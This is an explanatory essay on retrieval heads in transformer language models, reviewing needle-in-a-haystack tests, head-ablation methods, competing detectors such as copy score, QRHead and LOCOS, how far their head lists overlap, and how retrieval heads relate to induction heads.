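The needle about the sandwich in Dolores Park has been public since 2023, so it may be in the training data of newer models. Cengizhan Bayram, an independent researcher, avoided this problem in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, a preprint from June 2026. His needle is "The secret passphrase is" followed by five random letters and digits, which are new for each test, and the haystack comes from old books.

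Bayram looked for retrieval heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B. His detector is looser than the original because it credits a head when its strongest attention, at the point where the answer begins, falls anywhere in the needle, even if it isn't on the token that comes next. He counted a head as a retrieval head if it did this in more than 10% of tests, and found between 42 and 87 per model in his main run.

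He then ran the knockout on two of the four models, setting the output of every detected head to zero. He gave each model 50 tests at each of three text lengths (1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens) and counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact code.

| Model | Heads removed | Intact | Retrieval heads removed | Same number of random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 of 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
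| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 of 784 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The OLMo result is about as clear as such an experiment can be, but the Qwen result is weaker than it may look. Under exact-match scoring, a model that gets four of the five characters right scores zero. If each character were a separate token and Qwen copied each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole code right 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). The observed 0.58 could therefore come from a model that still copies fairly well, or from one that copies perfectly in some tests and fails completely in the rest.

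Bayram lists the main reasons for caution: he worked alone, no second researcher has reproduced the results, and his texts are short compared with the 128,000 tokens that such models can take. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports tests on longer inputs with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both images and text. Removing the top 5% of heads, 58 in all, caused severe failures at every text length and needle depth. When the removed heads had been detected on 8,000-token inputs, accuracy on inputs of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens still fell to 9.1% for text needles and to zero for image needles. This gives some support to the practice of detecting heads on short texts to save computing time.

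### What a collapse can show

A set of heads is necessary for a task in a given model if the model fails without them but still succeeds after losing other heads. Any larger set that contains a necessary one is also necessary, so removing 1,000 of OLMo's 1,024 heads would presumably bring its score to zero as well. Bayram's result therefore doesn't show that each of the 87 heads is useful, and the drop might come entirely from losing 20 of them. Removing heads in steps, as Wu and colleagues did, gives more information about which heads matter.

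Masking also doesn't show how a head contributes to copying, including whether a retrieval head works like an induction head. In the induction circuit, copying stops without the previous-token head, even though that head never attends to the token the model is about to copy. Retrieval heads do attend to that token, so they are better candidates for the copying step, but masking them could cause the same collapse even if some of them only prepared information for heads in later layers.

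*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes a procedure that tests a head by both removing and inserting its output. It uses two prompts that share the same text, only one of which asks for the target fact. The first test removes the head's output when the model runs on the prompt that asks for the fact and measures the harm, which is the usual test of necessity. The second test inserts that output when the model runs on the other prompt. If the probability of the target fact rises even though the question doesn't call for it, the head's output is enough to push the model towards that answer. The procedure also discards heads whose removal hurts matched control tasks as much as it hurts retrieval. Passing both tests is much stronger evidence that a head carries the answer than passing the first alone.

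### Other heads can take over

Masking can also make a set of heads look less important than it is, because other heads may take over once it is masked. Lin and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. At each step of the answer, they ran the model once, discarded the token it produced, and noted which heads had copied from the needle. They then masked those heads and reran the step. This lowered the score far more than masking the same number of heads from the top of a fixed ranking, which lowered it only at some context lengths and needle depths.

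In a second experiment they masked these momentary copying heads a few at a time and counted the new heads that began to copy. Once five or more were masked, an average of 4.5 to 7 of the model's top 20 retrieval heads newly started copying. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time 20 heads were masked. Lin and colleagues conclude that the heads active at each step are irreplaceable. That is a fair description of the outcome, but their method is bound to be harsh because it removes exactly the heads it finds copying the right token.

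These results make it hard to compile a complete list of retrieval heads, because some heads copy only when others fail, and a detector run on the intact model can miss them. Qwen's 0.58 in Bayram's experiment may reflect such backup heads, or heads that his detector overlooked. Other detectors find heads that the original one misses. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) ranks heads by how strongly they attend from the question to the relevant passage. Masking the top 32 heads from this ranking in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its needle-test score more than masking Wu and colleagues' top 32. Gema and colleagues argue that any detector based on literal copying will miss heads that help a model answer in different words.

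The damage from removing retrieval heads carries over between similar tasks. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested three models on eight fact-extraction tasks built from American companies' annual reports. Removing the heads that ranked highest for one task also hurt performance on the others in the same model, but removing the top heads for a given task was not consistently destructive across models. This suggests that each model has a shared pool of heads for these tasks, but a masking result from one model is a poor guide to the size of the effect in another.

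### Zeros and averages

Removing a head sounds like a single operation, but researchers do it in several ways, and the choice affects the result. Write a head's output on an input x as

o(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is its average output over some reference set of texts and δ(x) is the part that varies with the input. Zero ablation, which Bayram used, removes both terms. Mean ablation replaces the output with μ, so only δ(x) disappears.

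The difference matters because later layers learned to work with μ present. If a head always adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream, removing it can disrupt later layers even when it contributes nothing specific to the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) makes this argument and reports that a reduced model has to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation. Zero ablation can therefore make too many heads look necessary. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls it a clear test of necessity, but notes that mean ablation is less likely to produce internal states that never occur in normal operation.

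Mean ablation is also imperfect because its result depends on the reference texts used to compute the average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another in preliminary experiments. It treats a large effect from zeroing only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal. The two methods can still give similar results. In the GSM8K experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports a drop of 40.6% when the outputs of the five chosen heads were replaced with zeros and 36.3% when they were replaced with averages.

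Wu and colleagues' method is harder to classify. According to nightdessert, the public code masks a head in the attention matrix or, with a faster implementation of attention, masks the query. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, point out that masking the query changes where a head attends, but the head can still write something. If masking sets the query to zero, every attention score is zero, softmax gives every token equal weight, and the head writes the average of all the value vectors in the text. This stops the copying but keeps some of what the head usually adds, so it behaves more like mean ablation than like zeroing.

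Generic disruption is unlikely to explain the needle results. Zeroing 87 random heads in OLMo left its score at 1.00, so losing the average output of 87 heads does not by itself break the model on this task. A stricter control would draw the random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads, because disruption in the middle of the network may spread differently from disruption near the end. Bayram used a layer-matched control only in a separate experiment, which zeroed some of the rotary dimensions inside each head.

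### Do needle tests still tell models apart?

Many current models pass needle tests easily. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) reports near-perfect retrieval at all depths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with a slight dip at the longest length, for a model that uses full attention only sparingly. *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026), a developer's account of its own models, reports a modest decline near 256,000 tokens for the strongest variant. One answer in the card's transcripts includes a remark that a fact about storing honey might be a deliberate test or joke because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. *Physics of Language Models* reports that all 24 model configurations scored between 99.4% and 100% at 500 tokens, including models with much weaker recall on other tests.

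The test still distinguishes between small models, and between models working beyond their training length. *SATFormer* (2026) compares small models trained on 4,000 tokens and then extended to longer texts with YaRN, a method of adjusting RoPE. A standard transformer scored 68.0% at 4,000 tokens and 7.3% at 32,000, while one alternative design scored 88.7% and 65.3%.

In masking experiments, a perfect starting score makes any fall easy to see, but it can also hide damage. If removing some heads lowers the probability of the correct next token from 0.99 to 0.60, a model that always writes the most probable token still writes the correct one, and its score stays at 100%. Removing random heads may do this kind of damage even when it appears to have no effect on a needle test. That would help explain why removing random heads didn't lower OLMo's score on the needle test but greatly lowered Mistral's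 score on arithmetic.

A measure based on probabilities avoids the problem. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) describes "deceptive saturation" in Hunyuan-A13B, whose needle scores levelled off as training on long texts continued. The perplexity of the answer, which is low when the model gives the right words high probability, tracked the model's results on other long-context benchmarks much more closely than the needle score did. For masking, *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* uses a similar quantity, the average loss in log-probability of the correct answer y* when the outputs O_h of a set S of heads become zero:

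L(S) = E_x [ log p(y* | x) − log p(y* | x; O_h ← 0 for every h in S) ]

In the example above, the accuracy score registers no change, and L(S) is about 0.5 for that one token.

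## Do different detection methods find the same heads?

Every masking experiment starts from a ranked list of heads, and researchers have at least half a dozen methods for ranking them. The resulting lists only partly agree, so the choice of method affects which heads are masked.

### Attention at the answer and attention from the question

The copy score of Wu and colleagues counts a head when its strongest attention falls on the needle token that the model is about to write. Computing it requires generating a complete answer for every test. Bayram's looser detector counts attention anywhere in the needle when the answer begins, so it needs only one forward pass. A head that attends to the word "passphrase" in the needle as the model starts to answer passes Bayram's test and may be helping the model find the right sentence, but it scores nothing under the stricter rule because it isn't copying.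 A head that starts copying only at the second character of the code fails Bayram's test but scores under the stricter rule.

Zhang and colleagues moved the measurement to an earlier point, when the model is still reading the question. Their detector finds what they call query-focused retrieval heads, or QRHead. The input is a long text divided into documents, followed by a question q, and the researchers know which documents D* contain the evidence. The score of head h is

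QRscore_h(q) = (1/|q|) · Σ_(d in D*) Σ_(t in q) Σ_(s in d) A_h(t → s)

where A_h(t → s) is the attention weight from question token t to document token s, and |q| is the number of tokens in the question. In words, it is the share of a question token's attention that lands on the evidence, averaged over the question. If a question has four tokens and a head puts 30%, 10%, 0% and 0% of their attention on the right document, it scores 0.10. Averaging over a set of questions gives the ranking.

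This score counts attention weight even when it falls short of the maximum. The model doesn't have to answer correctly, or at all, so any dataset that marks the relevant documents will work. Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions from LongMemEval, which tests whether a chat assistant remembers earlier conversations. The score leaves out everything after the question ends, so it misses heads that become active only while the model is writing.

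### Scoring what a head writes

None of these scores involves the writing half of the head, but Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), a detector from Gema and colleagues, does. Their example is a needle that links a character called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower. If the question is, for example, who has been to Paris, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write something that favours "Yuki". The copy score counts this as a failure because the two don't match.

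LOCOS relies on the fact that each token y in the vocabulary has a vector u_y, its unembedding vector. The dot product of u_y with the final residual stream gives the token's logit, the raw score that softmax turns into a probability. The detector therefore asks how far the head's output points along u_y, where y is the correct next token. For a head attending from step t to position j, the contribution is

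φ(t, j) = α(t, j) · u_y · (W_O v_j)

where α is the attention weight and W_O v_j is what the head writes after reading position j. Gema and colleagues then compare the needle, which has n tokens, with the rest of the N tokens in view:

Φ⁺ = Σ φ(t, j) over positions j inside the needle

Φ⁻ = n/(N − n) · Σ φ(t, j) over positions j outside it

The factor in front of the second sum scales it down to the length of the needle. A head's score is the average of Φ⁺ − Φ⁻ over all steps where the model writes a correct answer token, in all tests that pass the ROUGE filter.

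They give an example with invented numbers. A 12-token needle sits in 3,000 tokens, and the head puts only 8% of its attention on the key word, but that word contributes 1.3. The whole needle contributes 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, which scales down to 0.23 for a 12-token span, so the contrast is about 4.5 and the head scores high. Yet the rest of the text contributes about twelve times as much as the needle to the head's total push towards "Yuki". A head can score high when the needle contributes much more per token than the rest of the text, even if most of the head's effect comes from elsewhere.

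LOCOS also measures only the direct route from a head to the output. An early head that matters because a later head reads its output will score low, and a previous-token head would score close to zero. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour late layers. When they corrected for what later layers do to a head's output in one model, the top-scoring heads were still in late layers.

The term "non-literal" can also mislead. NoLiMa, the benchmark on which Gema and colleagues run LOCOS, uses questions that share few words with the needle, but the answer is a name in the needle. The model still has to copy that name, and the hard part is finding the sentence that contains it.

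### Attribution and learned gates

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution, working backwards through the layers to divide the model's score for a chosen answer among the components that produced it. Each head's share is its relevance, R_h, and the method keeps only the positive part.

They compare two situations. In the open-book case, the prompt contains a passage that someone has altered so that it contradicts what the model learned in training, and the model gives the passage's answer. In the closed-book case there is no passage, and the model gives the true answer from memory. The score is

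D_h = average open-book R_h(altered answer) − average closed-book R_h(true answer)

The 100 heads with the highest D_h are "in-context heads", and the 100 with the lowest are "parametric heads", which supply facts learned in training. A second step splits the in-context heads into task heads, whose relevance falls mainly on the question, and retrieval heads, whose relevance falls on the answer in the passage. Relevance on the question peaks in the middle layers, and relevance on the answer peaks in later layers.

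Kahardipraja and colleagues then ran a test that none of the other detectors includes. They hid a poem's title in an unrelated biography and, without asking the model for the title, increased the retrieval heads' attention to it. Llama-3.1-8B wrote out the title with a recall of 93, compared with 16 when they increased the attention of random heads instead. The gap was at least as wide in Gemma 2 and Mistral. So the heads on this list copy what they attend to, which a list based on attention alone does not prove.

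DuoAttention, a method for saving memory, learns which heads need distant text. It gives each head a gate, a trainable number between 0 and 1 that mixes two versions of the head's output, one computed from the whole text and one from only the first few and the most recent tokens. Training leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and pushes the gates towards zero, with a penalty for changing the model's output. Heads whose gates stay high are retrieval heads, and the others are "streaming" heads. A gate responds to any change in the model's output, whatever its cause, so Gema and colleagues seem too harsh in grouping DuoAttention with methods that measure only where a head attends. For the same reason, a high gate shows only that a head needs distant text for something, which may not be copying.

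### How much the lists overlap

Because some researchers report overlap as the share of one list that appears in the other and some report the Jaccard similarity, their numbers look more different than they are. Two lists of equal length with a Jaccard similarity of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their heads. The last column of the table uses this conversion.

| What is compared | Model | Reported figure | Share of each list in common |
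|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass detector and copy score | Qwen2.5-7B | Jaccard 0.22 | 36% |
| The same, separate run | Qwen2.5-7B | Jaccard 0.14 | 25% |
| The same | OLMo-2-7B | Jaccard 0.47 | 64% |
| The same, separate run | Mistral-7B | Jaccard 0.36 | 53% |
| QRHead and copy score, top 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 heads | 25% |
| QRHead and copy score, top 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 heads | 50% |
| LOCOS and activation patching, top 10 | Qwen3-8B | 2 heads | 20% |
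| LOCOS and activation patching, top 10 | Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads | 30% |

The first four rows come from Bayram, who uses a variant of the original copy score. He feeds the model the correct answer and measures attention from the answer tokens back to the needle. The next two rows come from Zhang and colleagues. The last two, from Gema and colleagues, make a comparison with activation patching, which swaps a component's output between two runs of a model and measures the effect on the answer.

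Every overlap is well above chance. Two random lists of 32 heads from Llama's 1,024 would share one head on average, and two lists of 64 would share four. The detectors clearly respond to something in common, but in most rows their lists differ on at least half of the heads. Agreement is partial even in OLMo, where the two scores have a rank correlation of 0.54 across all heads. Bayram describes the rankings as similar but not identical.

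Noise alone would cause some disagreement between detectors, so it helps to know how consistent a single detector's results are. Zhang and colleagues ran their detector on three separate samples of 128 questions. Any two of the top-64 lists shared 51 to 53 heads (80% to 83%) for Llama and 50 to 57 for Qwen2.5-7B. Bayram's detector found almost the same heads in OLMo when he stored the model's parameters at lower precision, with 86 shared out of 91 on either list. The disagreement between QRHead and the copy score, which overlap by only 50%, therefore mostly reflects a real difference between the detectors.

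Part of that difference comes from the test data. Gema and colleagues report that the top head's copy score was 0.97 on needle tests and 0.03 on NoLiMa. They attribute the drop to the matching rule, since on NoLiMa the head attends to a word other than the one the model writes. The length of the answer may also contribute. If the score divides by the length of the needle, as in the original definition, a head that perfectly copied a two-token name from a 12-token needle would score only 0.17.

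Detectors also find heads in different parts of the network. In the three Qwen3 models, the ten highest-scoring heads under LOCOS are all in the last quarter of the layers (29 to 34 of 36 in the 8B model). In the two models where Gema and colleagues plotted both scores, the copy score also identified heads in early and middle layers. They warn that a claim about where retrieval happens, if based only on their map, would not hold with a different detector.

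### Which list does more damage?

One way to compare the lists is to remove the heads on each and see which removal lowers performance most. Gema and colleagues did this for six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. They selected heads using NoLiMa texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and tested on 800 other NoLiMa questions. They masked a head by replacing its query with its average query, so it still produces output but no longer attends specifically to the content needed to answer the question. (An appendix instead describes this step as setting the query to zero.) They scored answers by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the correct answer.

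| Qwen3-8B, 50 heads removed, chosen by | ROUGE-L on NoLiMa |
|---|---|
| nothing removed | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| LOCOS with attention weights in place of φ | 0.148 |
| copy score on needle tests | 0.292 |
| copy score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402 at every number of heads tried. Removing the heads LOCOS found lowered the score by far the most. Removing 50 of them took it close to zero in five of the six models and to about 0.1 in Qwen3-32B.

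The needle-against-background comparison accounts for much of the gap between LOCOS and the copy score on NoLiMa. The version in the third row of the table keeps that comparison but uses attention alone, ignoring what the head writes, and removing the heads it selects already lowers scores far more than removing those the copy score selects. LOCOS clearly beat this attention version on three models, tied on two, and lost on Gemma-3-27B, where removing 20 heads lowered the score to 0.369 with LOCOS and 0.118 with the attention version. Measuring what the heads write seems to make the detector more reliable across models, as Gema and colleagues conclude, but it isn't the main reason LOCOS beats the copy score on NoLiMa.

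LOCOS selects heads that push the model towards the correct answer, so removing them must lower the probability of that answer, whether or not they retrieve anything. To test whether this alone explains the effect of removing them, Gema and colleagues removed the heads with the most negative scores, which also push towards the answer but from text outside the needle. Performance stayed near the baseline. Removing the top-scoring heads also left the models' arithmetic and recall of well-known facts roughly intact, so these heads aren't general-purpose.

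The results carried over to other long-text tasks, though unevenly. With 50 LOCOS heads removed, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which asks where an object ended up after a series of moves in a long story. Removing random heads changed accuracy by at most 0.05 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Removing LOCOS heads did the most damage in only six of the 12. On MuSiQue, removing copy-score heads did more damage than removing LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. On BABILong, removing copy-score heads slightly raised accuracy in three models.

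Kahardipraja and colleagues report a similar comparison on question answering, where removing 20 of their in-context heads lowered recall about as much as removing 100 copy-score heads. The comparison uses their full list of in-context heads, including task heads that process the question. A model that can't process the question will do badly however well it copies, so the result is weak evidence about which method is better at finding heads that copy.

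The damage from removing heads is also a poor way to choose between detectors because answering from a long text takes several steps. The model has to understand the question, find the passage and write the answer. If different heads carry out these steps, removing the heads for any one step can break the process. Two lists of heads with little overlap can then both be necessary, and the list whose removal does more damage may simply cover the step that is easiest to disrupt.

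### Using the heads to search

Zhang and colleagues tested their heads by using them for retrieval, without removing any from the model. Their system, QRRetriever, splits a long text into chunks and runs the model on the text followed by the question. It ranks the chunks by the attention they receive from the question, averaged over 16 QRHead heads in the smaller models and 32 in a 70B model. Some chunks attract attention whatever the question, so QRRetriever subtracts the score each chunk gets when the question is just "N/A". The model then answers using only the top chunks.

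Zhang and colleagues tried this on LongMemEval and on CLIPPER, which asks whether claims about a book are true, with inputs of 90,000 to 120,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B did over 10% better on both than when it answered from the full text. The heads came from single-step LongMemEval questions, which were left out of the evaluation, so the improvement on CLIPPER suggests that the heads aren't specific to one dataset. Heads found on 32,000-token inputs retrieved 85.2% of the evidence in 128,000-token LongMemEval inputs, compared with 85.6% for heads found on inputs of that length.

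The choice of heads clearly affects how much evidence is found. With 16 heads per method, Llama-3.1-8B found 59.8% of the LongMemEval evidence using random heads, 81.5% using copy-score heads and 85.6% using QRHead. Averaging over every head in the model gave 73.2%. Most of QRHead's advantage over the copy score came from its scoring rule rather than its realistic data, at least in Llama on re-ranking. Applying QRHead's formula to ordinary needle tests raised the score from 43.4 to 46.8, and switching to real questions added at most 0.7.

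The benefit for final answers is less consistent. With the top five chunks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.5 on LongMemEval, against 58.4 for an earlier method that uses the attention of all heads. The 70B model scored 64.2 against 43.0. Llama-3.2-3B gained a lot on LongMemEval but nothing on CLIPPER, where it scored 25.2 with the full text and at most 24.4 with the selected chapters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small models are limited more by how well they write an answer than by how well they find the evidence.

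They also used the heads to re-order search results on BEIR, a collection of search tasks from different fields. The score, nDCG@10, is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten results. Keyword search alone averaged 38.4. Re-ordering its top 200 results with Llama-3.1-8B's QRHead raised this to 49.7. Using all heads gave 48.5, and asking the model to rank the passages in writing gave 46.3. With the 70B model, written ranking scored higher than QRHead, 51.9 to 50.1, but needed more than 200 separate calls to the model.

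### A list that changes at every step

All of these detectors average over many tests. Lin and colleagues tracked copying step by step in five models and compared the heads active at each step with the 20 strongest overall. The average Jaccard similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across models. Longer fixed lists lowered the similarity. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.35 for a list of 20 heads, 0.21 for 50 and 0.12 for 100. They conclude that even broad fixed lists miss most of the active heads.

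The numbers support the opposite conclusion. The Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared heads by the number of heads on either list, and that total is at least 100 when the fixed list has 100 heads. The average number of shared heads is therefore at least 100 × 0.1236, or about 12.4. On average, 13 heads are active at each step, so at least 95% of them are on the fixed list. The similarity is low because the other 87 or so heads on the list are inactive at any given step. The same calculation gives at least 89% for Qwen3-8B and about 99% for the other three models. For the top 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, it gives at least 54%.

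So a fixed list, if it is long enough, does include nearly all the heads that copy, but it doesn't determine which of them will copy the next word. That seems to depend on the state of the model. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to predict the active heads from the model's final hidden state, with F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.86. The model computes that state after all the heads have run, though, so this is closer to detecting which heads were active than to forecasting which will be. Correlations with the heads active one or two steps later were also high, above 0.9, which Lin and colleagues interpret as planning. The correlations could also arise because a model in the middle of copying a long code will probably still be copying two tokens later.

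They also compared the two kinds of list on question answering. The model answered HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts, but could see only the parts of the text that five heads attended to. The heads were either the five that the small network predicted at each step, a fixed five, or five random ones. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Model | Heads predicted at each step | Fixed heads | Random heads | No text at all |
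|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.456 | 0.398 | 0.272 | 0.252 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.384 | 0.428 | 0.226 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.286 | 0.278 | 0.210 | 0.220 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.284 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.192 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.202 | 0.186 | 0.086 | 0.172 |

The fixed list beats random heads in all five models, though by only 0.006 in Llama-2-13B. The step-by-step choice clearly improves on the fixed list only in Llama-3.1-8B, and it does worse in Llama-3.2-3B. All the scores are multiples of 0.002, which suggests 500 questions per model. If so, the differences of 0.006 and 0.008 in the middle rows amount to three and four questions. With ten heads instead of five, Llama-3.1-8B's scores were 0.286, 0.280 and 0.276, and neither kind of list did much better than random heads.

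### How definite is the set?

Which heads count as "the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B" depends on the detector, the test data and the cut-off, and changing any of them can replace half the list. The phrase is therefore safer as a description of a role than as the name of a fixed set. A minority of a model's heads connect a question or an answer to a distant passage, and several independent methods find overlapping parts of that minority.

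Claims about retrieval heads as a group tend to hold when the detection method changes. In one of his main experiments, Bayram disabled some of the dimensions inside each retrieval head of Qwen2.5-7B. He then repeated the experiment with heads selected by copy score. Only about a quarter of the heads were the same, but recall collapsed in both versions. Claims about individual heads, their number or their layers are much less reliable.

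A detector that misses retrieval heads can also contaminate the control group, because the missed heads are counted as "non-retrieval" heads. When Bayram disabled the same dimensions in Mistral-7B's control heads, which his single-pass detector had not flagged, recall fell to 0.585, which would suggest that retrieval has no particular location in the model. When he defined the groups by copy score instead, disabling the control heads' dimensions left recall at 1.00, while disabling the retrieval heads' dimensions reduced it to zero. He ran each version only once, but the model was the same and only the list of heads changed.

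## Would an ordinary induction head pass the retrieval-head test?

The detectors record where a head attends or what it writes, but not how it finds the position to attend to. An induction head, which attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token, might get a high retrieval score without using the question. The definitions alone partly answer whether it would.

### Two definitions that coincide during copying

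Let x_m be the last token the model has written, y the token it is about to write, and n the position that gets most of a head's attention. The definitions of induction heads and retrieval heads put different conditions on n.

- **Induction:** x_(n−1) = x_m. The token just before n is the same as the token the model has just written.
- **Retrieval:** x_n = y, and n lies inside the needle. The token at n is the one the model is about to write.

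When the model recites the needle word for word, a single position meets both conditions. Suppose the needle contains "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" and the model has just written "a". An induction head attends to the token after an earlier "a". If that "a" is the one in the needle, the head attends most strongly to "sandwich", which the model is about to write, so Wu and colleagues would count the token as copied.

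The two tests differ in several other ways.

| | Induction test, Olsson and colleagues | Retrieval test, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 25 random tokens, repeated four times | a needle in long natural text, with a question |
| Distance to the right token | at most 74 tokens | up to about 50,000 tokens |
| Attention | average weight on the right tokens | all or nothing, for the largest weight |
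| Writing half | must raise the probability of the attended token | not measured |

An induction head that matches only over short distances could fail the retrieval-head test. A head that attends to the right token but lowers that token's probability could pass the test without being an induction head.

### The step at which the detector reads attention

The "sandwich" example works only if the detector reads the attention during the step that produces "sandwich", when "a" is still the latest token. If it read the attention one step later, the same scoring rule would give high scores to echo heads.

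| When the detector reads attention | Latest token | Induction head attends to | Echo head attends to | Which head gets credit for "sandwich" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The step that produces "sandwich" | a | sandwich | a | induction head |
| One step later | sandwich | in | sandwich | echo head |

The two kinds of head are different enough that TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, part of a software library for interpretability research, has a separate detection pattern for each. (It calls echo heads "duplicate token heads".)

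Wu and colleagues compare a head's attention with "the current token being generated", which suggests the earlier step, but they don't say which token's attention they read. Later researchers are more explicit. Lin and colleagues take the attention from the final token of the input and compare its strongest target with the token the model predicts next. Ma and Okazaki, who ran the original script, write that the attention vector at answer step t has |x′| + t − 1 entries, where |x′| is the length of the text. With a text of 5,000 tokens, the vector has 5,002 entries when the model is about to write its third answer token, "sandwich". Two of those entries are for "eat" and "a", and "sandwich" has no entry yet.

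Some code supports the same reading. A modified copy of nightdessert's repository includes a script that plots one head's attention while a model answers. On each pass, the script feeds in the latest token, picks the most probable next token and stores it with the attention from that pass. The script is not the official detector, so it is weaker evidence than the two written definitions. The earlier step is also the only one that makes sense if the score is meant to explain copying, because attention computed after the model has written "sandwich" can't have affected the choice of that word.

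The definition of a retrieval head is easy to get wrong. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses retrieval heads to steer a model's attention as it writes. It defines the attention at step t as coming from a text that ends in token x_t, before the model has produced x_(t+1). It then describes a retrieval head as one that attends, at step t, to an earlier copy of x_t. Read literally, that describes an echo head. The slip doesn't affect the method, which uses the QRHead list.

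### Too many matches

The example so far has assumed that the head finds the right "a". If "a" makes up 2% of a 50,000-token haystack, about a thousand tokens directly follow an "a". A head that matches only the last token cannot distinguish "sandwich" from the rest, and would pick it about once in a thousand tries.

Rarer words are much easier for an induction head to copy. Suppose the haystack often contains "eat", "in", "on", "a" and the phrase "on a", but never contains "sandwich", "Dolores", "Park", "sunny" or "eat a". Suppose also that the answer begins with "eat", and that a head with several equally good matches always picks a wrong one. The table shows which of the ten needle tokens would be copied by two idealised induction heads, one that matches the last token and one that requires the last two tokens to match.

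| Token the model is about to write | Match on the last token | Match on the last two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| eat | no | no |
| a | no | no |
| sandwich | no | yes |
| in | yes | yes |
| Dolores | no | yes |
| Park | yes | yes |
| on | yes | yes |
| a | no | yes |
| sunny | no | no |
| day | yes | yes |
| Retrieval score | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Both heads score well above Wu and colleagues' threshold of 0.1. By the definitions, an ordinary induction head would pass the retrieval-head test as long as its matching still works over long distances. A score just above the threshold does not distinguish a retrieval head from an induction head.

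The two strongest heads in Llama-2-7B-80K average scores of 0.94 and 0.92, which are hard to reach by matching one token because many words in an English sentence are common. These heads must be matching longer stretches of text, using information from the question, or both. Longer matches are plausible because even the toy induction heads Redwood studied fit a two-token rule better than a one-token rule.

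The needle test also makes longer matches easier than they might seem. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the model recites the whole needle, beginning "The best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat". By the time it reaches "eat", it has written ten words that appear in that order only in the needle. The question contains most of the same words, but there "San Francisco" ends the sentence. A head that matched just the last three words, "Francisco is to", would have only one candidate. (While the model is writing the opening words, a head that attends to the copy in the question gets no credit, because the question isn't part of the needle.)

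### The first word of the answer

Longer matches don't help when the model hasn't yet written anything that matches the passage. If the contract with a notice period reads "either party may end this agreement by giving ninety days' warning" and the user asks how long the notice period is, the model may simply answer "Ninety". The tokens just before its answer are the end of the question, and nothing like them comes before "ninety" in the contract. An induction head with nothing to match puts its attention weight on the first token of the text. Some other head has to use the question to find the passage.

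Such a head could still be built much like an induction head. In both, the matching half compares a summary of the current situation with a summary stored at each earlier token, and the writing half copies the token with the best match. The heads differ in what the two summaries contain.

| Kind of match | Summary at the latest token | Summary at each earlier token |
|---|---|---|
| One-token induction | the latest token | the token just before it |
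| Longer prefix | the last few tokens | the few tokens before it |
| Loose induction | the meaning of the latest token | the meaning of the token before it |
| Question-driven | what the question asks for | what the surrounding sentence is about |

Olsson and colleagues count loose matching as induction, suggesting that induction heads in large models complete A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* and B\* only resemble A and B. Question-driven matching goes beyond this, because the model doesn't have to repeat anything. It would also require replacing the previous-token head with earlier-layer heads that gather a sentence's topic and write it into the residual stream at each word.

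A single head can use several kinds of match at once, and their scores add up, because queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream, which is the sum of what earlier components wrote. In the earlier example, a thousand positions follow an "a". If the question's topic adds 3 points to the score of words in the needle sentence, "sandwich" gets about 20 times the weight of a word that follows "a" in the haystack (e³ ≈ 20). That is only about 2% of the head's attention, but it is the largest weight, which is all the retrieval score requires. The word "sunny" also follows an "a" in the needle and gets the same 3 points, so the head would still need "eat" to choose between the two.

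This makes it slightly misleading to ask whether a head is an induction head or a retrieval head. A head could match recent text and use the question in the prompt only to choose between several matches, or it could use that question to find the passage and recent text only to track its position while copying.

### Wu and colleagues' reasons for a distinction

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval heads are closely connected to induction heads but argue that their work is not a "rediscovery" of what Olsson and colleagues found. They cite differences in model size, the kind of task, and what the heads compute. The first two differences appear only in the ICLR version.

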